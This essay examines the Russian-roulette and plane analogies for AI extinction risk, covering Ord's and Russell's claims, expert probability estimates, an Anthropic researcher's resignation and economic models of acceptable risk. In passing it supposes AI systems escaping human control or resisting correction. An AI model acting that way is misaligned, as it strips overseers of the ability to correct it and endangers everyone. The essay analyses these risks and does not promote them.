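The cosmologist Martin Rees used the image of Russian roulette in a 2003 book about whether civilisation would survive the century. Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, quotes him as saying that playing would be "blazingly foolish" unless "you hold your life very cheap indeed". Rees's player fires for a wager, but most people who have since applied the image to AI leave the wager out.

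### Ord's one in six

The best-known figure comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk this century at "around one in six: Russian roulette" in *The Precipice* (2020). By existential risk he meant human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers.

Ord's one in six is his total for all the dangers he considered. In an interview with Lofthouse, he gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing such a catastrophe, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and climate change 1 in 1,000. Quoting one in six as his estimate for AI overstates it by two-thirds. His 10% for AI matches the figure in the plane analogy, but it covers the next hundred years, while the control question had no time limit.

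The Russian roulette comparison makes Ord's total of one in six sound more exact than he intended. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) calls it "quite a specific number, and an alarming one". But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces a passage in which Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as precise. He wanted to show the right order of magnitude, so he wasn't claiming to distinguish one in six from one in ten.

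Ord's one-in-six estimate also allows for people's efforts to protect themselves, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the risk we face if nobody acts. He wrote that humanity was perhaps heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, a risk of 33%, but that he expected us to remove one before pulling the trigger.

### Russell's charge

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, has used both the plane and Russian roulette as analogies. Fortune (2023) reports that at the CogX festival in September 2023, he asked the audience whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested. "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," he added. He gave no odds of a crash and didn't need any, because his complaint was that nobody had checked the plane.

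He was much angrier in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of The Diary Of A CEO podcast released on 4 December 2025. He said that the heads of AI companies "are playing Russian roulette with every human being", and described them coming into our houses without permission, putting a gun to our children's heads and pulling the trigger.

Russell repeated the charge at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He told the news agency AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to the AFP story, carried by Courthouse News, he spoke on a Tuesday. Bove (2026) quoted the same words in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* on Wednesday 18 February 2026, so Russell spoke on the 17th.

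On the podcast, he also said that the risk of extinction was worse than the risk in Russian roulette, even according to the people developing the technology. He cited Dario Amodei's 25% and a figure of 30% from Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI. Both are above the 16.7% risk from one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, though Amodei's figure wasn't specifically for extinction. He didn't base the comparison on the surveys of researchers, whose 10% is below 16.7%.

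Other writers have implied different odds. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Nautilus* in 2023 that nobody can control an AI that improves itself. They wrote that even "safer AI" would be Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". With five bullets in six chambers, the risk would be 83%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", without giving any odds.

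### The revolver and the plane compared

| | Revolver | Plane in the analogy | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the odds come from | Counting chambers | Engineers' judgement | Researchers' judgement |
| What the risk buys | Nothing, or a bet | A trip people want to make | Possibly cures, wealth and protection from other dangers |
| How to reduce the risk | Remove the bullet or don't play | Find the fault and repair it | Research, testing and better control |
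| What happens on the next try | Same odds after every spin | Depends on the fault | Depends on how the next system differs |
| Who gets hurt | The player, or whoever is in front of the gun | Everyone aboard | Potentially everyone, including the developers |

Russian roulette is a poor match for the state of knowledge about AI. The player knows the odds and is unsure only where the bullet is. When one AI researcher gives a 2% chance of disaster and another gives 50%, they disagree about how many bullets are in the gun and whether it is loaded at all.

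The most important change is that Russian roulette has no prize, so you should refuse to play at any odds, even with a million chambers in the revolver. Anyone who accepts the picture has already accepted that nobody should develop AI, whatever the surveys found. Even proof that the true risk was 0.1% would not affect the argument.

The size of the risk does matter for a plane. Passengers accept roughly a one in 5.6 million chance of a fatal accident because they want to get somewhere, and they would refuse to fly at one in ten. Between those figures, they would have to weigh the danger against the trip. Developing AI is more like flying than Russian roulette, since it also offers things people want. Russell himself told The Diary Of A CEO that AI could be a tool for doing "more and better things than we can unaided". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls the roulette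 comparison "misplaced" and prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

The plane analogy is too favorable to AI because plane passengers know their destination, whereas we would be taking the risk of AI without knowing where it leads. Russell says he has asked AI researchers, economists and science fiction writers to describe a world in which AI does all human work and which we would want our children to live in, and that none of them could.

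Roulette also removes the idea of a malfunction, because a revolver that kills the player has worked properly. When a plane crashes, something has gone wrong, and engineers can look for the fault before the next flight. The control question was about this kind of disaster, in which people lose control of something they built for another purpose. Roulette leaves little room for safety research, unless you imagine someone taking bullets out, as Ord does.

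Russell has a related objection to p(doom). He says aliens in a bar could sensibly bet on whether humans will go extinct, but humans are "not just betting" because their actions affect the result. This is a good reason to be careful with any fixed probability, including a revolver's one in six.

The roulette picture is most useful for showing who is put at risk. Players usually risk only their own lives, but in Russell's version the gun is pointed at other people's children, who never agreed to play. The developers are in danger too, though. Russell said on the podcast that they know their work might end life on Earth, including their own lives and their families'. In that respect they are more like pilots, who share their passengers' danger, than like a gunman who is safe himself.

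### Pulling the trigger again

Someone who survives one round of roulette can play another. If each attempt carries the same risk *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance of surviving one attempt, and multiplying it by itself gives the chance of surviving them all.

| Risk taken | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
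|---|---|---|
| One pull of the trigger | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| Four pulls, spinning the cylinder each time | 1 − (5/6)⁴ | About 52% |
| Five independent flights at 10% | 1 − 0.9⁵ | About 41% |

Five flights with a 10% risk of death each don't add up to a 50% risk, because a passenger who dies on one flight doesn't take the later ones. In Russian roulette, the risk also depends on whether the player spins the cylinder between pulls. Without spinning, four pulls use up four of the six chambers and the risk rises to 67%.

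Repetition is central to Ord's argument. In *The Precipice* he calls the current level of risk "unsustainable", because humanity couldn't survive many centuries of it. At one in six per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries is about 16%. He put the risk in the twentieth century at one in a hundred, and at that rate the chance of disaster would take about 69 centuries to reach one half. He expected the risk to keep rising each century if our power continued to grow faster than our wisdom.

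AI Impacts asked respondents for one total probability. The control question covers "future advanced AI systems" together, so a researcher who answered 10% had already counted every model that anyone will ever build. If a speaker treats each release as another pull of the trigger, with a 10% risk each time, the total reaches 41% after five models and 88% after twenty. A total risk of 10% spread evenly over twenty models comes to about 0.5% each.

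Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is also easy to misread as a yearly risk. A 10% risk every year would come to about 65% over ten years.

Even someone who does give the next model a 10% chance of causing disaster would have to check that the risks are independent before using the formula. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new plane has a design fault that will make it crash on its first flight, and are sure it is otherwise safe. The risk over five flights is still 10%, because a plane that survives the first flight doesn't have the fault. If each flight carried an independent 10% risk, the risk over five flights would be 41%.

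AI fits neither case exactly. Developers train successive models in similar ways, so a weakness in their methods could affect every model. But a weakness that is harmless in today's models might become dangerous once a system is capable enough to resist correction. In roulette, earlier survival is no evidence about the next round if the player spins the cylinder again, whereas twenty AI releases without a catastrophe are good evidence about similarly capable systems and much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

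The danger from AI may also be temporary. Bostrom, summarising earlier work, separates background risks, which build up for as long as we live with them, from the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. If humanity came through that transition with systems it could trust, it might not have to take the same risk again.

### Who holds the gun?

Russell's defenders can reply that he uses the image to show who is endangering whom, not to weigh AI's benefits. His words on the podcast support them. He did mention a prize, imagining the developers saying "possibly we'll get incredibly rich", but then he asked, "Did they ask us?" and answered, "No." In his version, the developers collect the winnings while everyone else shares the danger.

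In New Delhi, Russell was mainly accusing governments of allowing technology executives to play Russian roulette, though the headline on Bove's article focuses on the executives. He also told AFP that he believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm". According to Bove, Russell thinks they can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

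The exact odds matter less for this purpose. If your neighbour points a revolver with one bullet in it at your house and pulls the trigger for a bet, he wrongs you whether the gun has six chambers or sixty, and offering you a share of the winnings afterwards doesn't put it right.

But governments do let people impose small risks on others. Regulators let airliners fly over houses, for example, because the risk to the people below is tiny and the public benefits from air travel. So to show that governments are failing in their duty over AI, Russell has to address the size of the risk and what the public might gain. His analogy of the untested plane does this better than his analogy of the revolver, because it puts the burden on the companies to show that the risk is small.

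Russell's own proposals don't fit the roulette analogy either. The only sensible advice to a roulette player is never to play, yet he hesitated when the podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, offered him an imaginary button that would stop AI progress forever. He said he would press one that paused it for 50 years, so that people could work out how to make AI safe and how to live with it, much as someone might ground a plane that needs repairs.

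## Who are the passengers and the pilots?

The question "Would you board?" applies to someone at the gate who can stay safe by walking away and who risks only their own life by boarding.

Nobody can opt out of the risk from advanced AI the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane. If a system escaped control and killed everyone, the dead would include people who had never used a chatbot. Someone who says they wouldn't board the plane can still use ChatGPT at work without contradicting themselves, because giving it up would barely change their own risk. Nor does using a chatbot mean agreeing that its maker may build superintelligence, in the way that buying a plane ticket means agreeing to fly.

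So the question is a poor model of individual choice. That may strengthen the complaint behind it, because carrying people onto a dangerous plane is worse than offering them a seat. The exact odds also matter less, as with Russell's revolver. In the paragraph after the plane analogy, Harari and colleagues made a comparison that works better here, pointing out that we don't let biotech labs release new viruses to impress shareholders. It fits better because people can't opt out of an epidemic the way they can decline to board a plane.

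The passengers also want different things. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient with such a disease might reasonably accept a 10% risk for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might not. Airline passengers can each choose whether to fly, but a decision about AI applies to everyone. Either way, some people will live with a choice they would have rejected.

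Nobody could ever get everyone's permission to develop AI, so a more reasonable complaint is that private companies are making a decision that belongs to the public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, partly agrees. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is narrower than a say in whether anyone builds it.

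### Who is in the cockpit?

The engineers in the original analogy are conference authors, most of whom have no say in what the leading laboratories build. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the respondents to the 2024 ESPAI as mostly academics without a company affiliation. AI Impacts appears to have posted those results in September 2026, so they are newer than the October 2023 answers. Alexander reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. He doesn't say whether the first figure comes from the general question or the control question, so we can't tell from it whether worry has grown.

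Laboratory staff are closer to the engineers in the story, and the executives are closer to the pilots. The public heard from both groups in September 2026.

On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

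Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

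GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" in his post, a qualification that most retellings left out. He worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point of threatening humanity, but he didn't explain how it would then kill everyone.

These statements are good evidence of what some people inside the laboratories believe. Marcus (2026) thinks the 2030 scenario is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* he accepts that Coxon can testify to what may be common thinking at the two companies. He adds that some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Hubinger's expertise is more relevant because he works on alignment. But people often go into alignment research because they are already worried, so his figure doesn't show what a typical employee believes.

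The size of the audience isn't evidence either. The blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about six million. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people often find a claim more plausible simply because they see it repeatedly, which can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

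### Boeing's head of safety

Axios responded with a new version of the plane analogy. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

The warning now comes from one official responsible for safety at the company that makes the plane. This fixes the biggest weakness of the *Times* essay, which wrongly presented conference authors as the people behind the leading AI companies. But the figure is now one man's estimate, whereas the earlier one came from about half of a group of researchers, so the surveys are still a better guide to how common the worry is.

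This version also makes the dangerous plane one that Boeing hasn't finished, which matches Hubinger's view that today's models carry little risk. A sensible passenger could take today's flight and object to the next plane, whereas in Harris and Raskin's version the only decision is whether to get on.

The comparison with Hubinger's estimate works only if "ends in catastrophe" means that the whole generation of aircraft crashes together, with everyone aboard, a risk no real safety chief has ever had to estimate. If the phrase meant at least one fatal crash somewhere in the fleet, 10% would be unremarkable. At the recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a fleet of 500 planes each making four flights a day would reach a 10% chance of a fatal crash in about ten months.

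### Ten percent of what?

Reporters often list well-known people's estimates side by side, even though they are for different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton has given several estimates, two of which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Problem*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives a range for Amodei that is lower than the 25% he gave in 2025.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Reported by |
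|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None given | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
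| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level | Alexander |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | None given | Alexander |

Hinton's answers may be more consistent than they look. The 10% was what he would tell governments about the next 20 years, while the figure above 50% had no deadline and was for an "existential threat", which can include more than extinction. Reports also differ on what outcome his 10–20% refers to, with Lichtenberg giving it as the chance of a "catastrophe".

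Amodei's figures don't name extinction, and a world dictatorship built on AI would surely count as things going really badly.

Hubinger's wording comes closest to a crash with no survivors, but it is slightly ambiguous too. Read literally, "AI could kill all humans" followed by "it is >10%" might mean a greater than 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. Axios took it as the chance of extinction, which seems the natural reading of a reply to a post about everyone dying.

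### Do the pilots trust the plane?

A nervous passenger may relax when the pilots take their seats, since the pilots know more about the plane and will die if it crashes. Many people reason the same way about AI developers, concluding that if they carry on working, they must think the risk is small. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke says a common reaction to Coxon's posts was that nobody could believe AI might kill everyone and merely post about it on Twitter.

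This works for real pilots because a pilot who distrusts the plane can stay safe by refusing to fly. But AI developers who expect rivals to build the same system would still face its risks if they resigned.

Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% if she shuts the laboratory down and leaves the field to less careful competitors, and 10% if she stays and pushes the others towards better safety methods. By her estimates, staying is safer, though 10% is still a terrible risk. She would make the same choice if the figures were 62% and 60%, or 2.1% and 0.1%, so we can infer from it which option she thinks is safer, but not how dangerous she thinks either one is.

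An ordinary employee's behaviour reveals even less. An engineer who resigned would lose a large salary and hardly change what a company of thousands does. Someone who put the risk at 30% might still stay, just as people who are very worried about the climate still fly.

Coxon and Hubinger both take the danger seriously. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes their situation as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, since stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger accepted this as a good enough reason to stay, but Coxon did not and left.

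The reasoning is also suspiciously convenient, because every lab can tell itself it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. If each stays in the race because of the others, together they may create a danger none of them would have chosen. Coxon saw signs of this from inside. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

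Competition from rivals is only part of Amodei's explanation for building AI. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also hopes that a company that is both careful and profitable will make others compete on safety. Someone who expects benefits that large could think the flight is worth a substantial risk, so his decision to build is compatible with a high estimate of the danger. It still leaves the consent problem of whether he may accept that risk for everyone else.

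Money matters as well. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and Axios notes that investors press the companies to build quickly. A pilot who will earn a fortune for completing the flight has a reason to take off in bad weather. He also has a reason to persuade himself that the weather isn't so bad, and if he does, his stated estimate of the crash risk will be too low.

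The critics don't agree that money is the motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the companies could stop developing the alarming systems and lose almost no expected revenue. He thinks these systems are all of one narrow type, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He guesses that the companies continue because they see superintelligence as a kind of deity that will heal the world or destroy it. Newport also writes that Anthropic's staff declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither of the posts he quotes says this. Hubinger and Marks described the danger and did not discuss stopping.

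On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. To paddo, this showed that the dispute had always been about who gets to steer, not about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wanted a slower pace and outside evaluators inside the companies. In the analogy, Amodei is a pilot who agrees with the engineer who walked off the plane but keeps preparing for takeoff, so passengers can't treat his presence in the cockpit as reassurance.

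### A field that doesn't act worried

The laboratories at least talk about extinction. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would expect far more alarm from other researchers than he sees, on social media and elsewhere in public, if half of machine-learning researchers really saw a 10% chance that their field's work would end in catastrophe.

Bensinger thought many of the researchers were confusing cautious predictions with cautious decisions rather than lying. He explained the difference with an example from Yudkowsky. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income is being cautious if they assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is being cautious if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects sounds cautious, but it is reckless if nobody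 prepares for anything worse.

He suggested other causes too. Researchers may be waiting for an unmistakable alarm, or for colleagues to speak first so that they don't look foolish. They may assume that future systems will resemble the harmless ones they know. And extinction is so abstract that people can discuss it more calmly than a single child's illness.

One critic replied that most researchers never had a 10% credence to act on. In this view, they distrust long theoretical arguments without data, and they don't normally consider extinction by AI as a possible outcome. When surveyed, they give a number, but it doesn't guide their everyday work. The 2023 ESPAI gives this reply some support, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The same critic also raised non-response bias.

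But separating the engineers from the pilots resolves part of the puzzle. A researcher who improves medical scans has no dangerous project to abandon, and her quitting would not slow OpenAI down. Her silence is less surprising than silence from the people building the most powerful systems. By 2026, many of those people were speaking up, including the employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

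### Warnings as a sales pitch

No airline would advertise that its planes might crash, so a warning from Boeing's head of safety would sound like an admission against the company's interests. But Axios reports that some people took Hubinger's post as calculated fear marketing, coming when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

The suspicion makes sense because power and danger go together in AI in a way they don't in aviation. A higher chance of crashing doesn't make a plane better at carrying passengers, but an AI system capable of defeating all of humanity would also be capable of routine work such as accounting. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and adds that companies seeking such enormous sums need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still help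 to sell the product, "intentional or not", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads the warnings as a claim that the insiders' own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and he thinks they distract from the damage AI already does. He is right that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business, but the models also became much more useful over the same years, so rising investment doesn't show that fear attracted it.

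Other critics suspect the companies of wanting regulation that only large firms could afford to follow. Alexander rejects all these theories as clearly false. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried, including the academics in the ESPAI and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, which has been true only since May 2023, when Hinton left Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, even though he would benefit from sounding worried if fear increased sales.

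Alexander's best evidence about the executives is the dates of their statements. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety. He can't have invented the fear to raise Anthropic's share price, because he expressed it before he founded the company. But these old statements don't rule out that he now chooses when and how loudly to express it.

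Some of the people giving warnings have also risked or given up money to do so. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but in the same post he accused the company of irresponsibility and suggested that a ban might be needed, statements that are unlikely to raise its share price.

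Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, suspects a different kind of campaign. He argues that Coxon belonged to a network of AI-risk activists before he joined either company, and that the network helped stage his exit. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had clearly arranged some publicity in advance, as people who resign to deliver a message usually do. Goertzel himself says that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. His theory is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory, because it makes Coxon an opponent of the companies instead of someone promoting them.

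Most of this evidence doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still impress investors. The argument is weaker because, in their paid advertising, the companies seem to prefer promoting convenience to warning of an apocalypse. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies.

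## What is the alternative to boarding?

Refusing to board is an easy choice when staying at the airport is safe and the trip is ordinary. People might choose differently if the airport were about to come under attack, or if the plane were going to the only hospital that could treat them.

A simple rule covers all of these cases. Let staying at the gate be worth 1, arriving safely *V*, and crashing 0. If the chance of a crash is *p*, boarding is the better bet on average when

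(1 − *p*) × *V* > 1

At a 10% risk, *V* has to be more than about 1.11, so the rest of your life must be about 11% better if you arrive than if you stay. For someone with 40 years left, the trip would have to be worth about 4.4 extra years of life, and no holiday is worth that much. At the real risk of about one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, the same person's trip only has to be worth about four extra minutes of life. A cure that doubled your remaining years would make *V* equal to 2 and justify any risk below 50%.

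If the gate is dangerous too, with a chance *b* of dying there, staying is worth less and the rule becomes

(1 − *p*) × *V* > 1 − *b*

When *b* is 20%, a flight with a 10% risk is worth taking even if the destination is no better than home. When *b* is 5%, *V* must exceed about 1.06 for the same flight to be worth taking. This assumes that passengers escape the danger at home by flying. If they face it either way, it reduces the value of both choices equally and doesn't affect the decision.

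For AI, *b* is the chance of some other catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented. Toby Ord's rough estimates for this century, one in six for all existential risks and one in ten for AI, leave about 7% for everything else. If a successful superintelligence removed that entire 7%, it would need to improve the future by only about another 3% to justify a 10% risk. Even the original 11% seems like a small improvement to require of a technology that might cure most diseases, but whether AI could achieve it depends on how much better life can get.

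### How much is wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2023), which happens to share its title with Harris and Raskin's talk. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Economists value a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A yearly risk of 1% is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth having. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show that the decision can depend on a difference too small for any survey to detect.

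As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure by a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

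| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones's second model is closer to the plane. Society either adopts AI and takes the whole risk at once, or carries on without it, with 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. These are the largest risks worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, lifespan doubled |
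|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a 10% risk. On Jones's scale, death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6, but no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7. In the boarding rule, *V* is therefore at most 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, which would justify a risk of about 14%. But ordinary economic growth will take people part of the way to 7 without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

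Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. If AI doubled lifespans, a 10% risk would be acceptable at every value of γ in the table. Without longer lives, that risk is acceptable only if γ is close to 1, a case Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 1 or less, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Under the model, the acceptable level of risk also varies from person to person. Someone in a poor country has much more to gain from extra consumption than the average American does, and could sensibly accept a risk that the American would refuse.

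### Surgery for a fatal disease

Bostrom, who rejected the Russian roulette comparison, argues mainly from the prospect of longer life. He thinks staying off the plane isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. An operation could kill the patient, but without one the small daily risk of dying keeps adding up.

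Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that success would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases the average person's expected remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. This is the boarding rule with *V* equal to 35. If success added only 20 years, *V* would be 1.5 and the limit would fall to 33%.

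Disputing the 1,400 years alone does little to weaken the argument. Someone who thought a life 35 times as long was only twice as good would still accept any risk below 50%. To turn down a 10% risk on these terms, you would have to think that the extra life was worth almost nothing, or that success was very unlikely to bring it.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, as in the plane analogy. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately is best under his formula, because a year's wait would lower the risk by one percentage point, while he assumes that 2.5% of people would die during that year. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best wait is about 1.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4%.

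Higher risks justify longer waits. With a starting risk of 50% and the slower rate of safety progress, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 9.4 years. But if safety work reduces the risk by only 0.1% of its level each year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately, even at a starting risk of 80%, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

Bostrom's assumed annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. He gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left, as if the young and old were equally likely to die. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population.

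The lower rate reverses Bostrom's answer for a 10% risk with slow safety progress. If the launch happens now, the expected number of survivors is 90% of 8 billion, or 7.2 billion. If it happens in a year, at a risk of 9%, the expected number is 91% of 7.94 billion, which is more than 20 million higher. His broader point still holds, because some people will die while others wait for a safer launch.

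In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system with general human-level abilities, because they can study that system directly. In many of these models, the best course is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Whose lives count?

The surgery analogy treats humanity as a single dying patient. Every person will die, but humanity is not dying, because new people are born. Failed surgery ends one life, while a failed launch would also prevent all later generations from being born.

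Bostrom deliberately left those generations out and counted only the interests of people alive today. In the comments on his paper, he told readers that this is not the view "I would all-things-considered endorse". In 2003 he had shown that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still read the new paper as a case for acceleration and called that position "abhorrent". Häggström is 58, and by Bostrom's reckoning older people have more reason than the young to want an early launch, but that assumes they care mainly about their own survival and share his view of the benefits.

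For someone who cares about humanity's survival, the main danger in waiting a year is that something else destroys humanity in that time. If the chance of that is 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile even if safety work reduces a 10% risk from AI only slowly. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against these other dangers and was surprised to find that it could still be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

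Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution in these models. When Jones gave future people more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth at a γ of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubled lifespans, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. The second result assumes the only choice is between dangerous AI now and no such AI ever. If a safer system could bring longer lives 20 years later, future generations would lose very little from the delay.

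Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

### Do the benefits need the dangerous plane?

The boarding rule should count only the benefits that the dangerous system would add over safer ones. Suppose superintelligence would make life 50% better, but safer kinds of AI could make it 40% better without the risk. With a 10% chance of disaster, superintelligence has an average value of 1.35, so the safer systems are the better choice at 1.4. With that alternative, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to about 7%.

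Jones mentions protein folding and drug discovery as examples of what AI already does for medicine, and neither requires a system that could escape human control. Defenders of superintelligence can reply that such tools may cure particular diseases without stopping ageing, which accounts for nearly all of the 1,400 years. Nobody knows how much of that benefit a safer system could provide.

Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to spread. But superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

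### A later, safer flight

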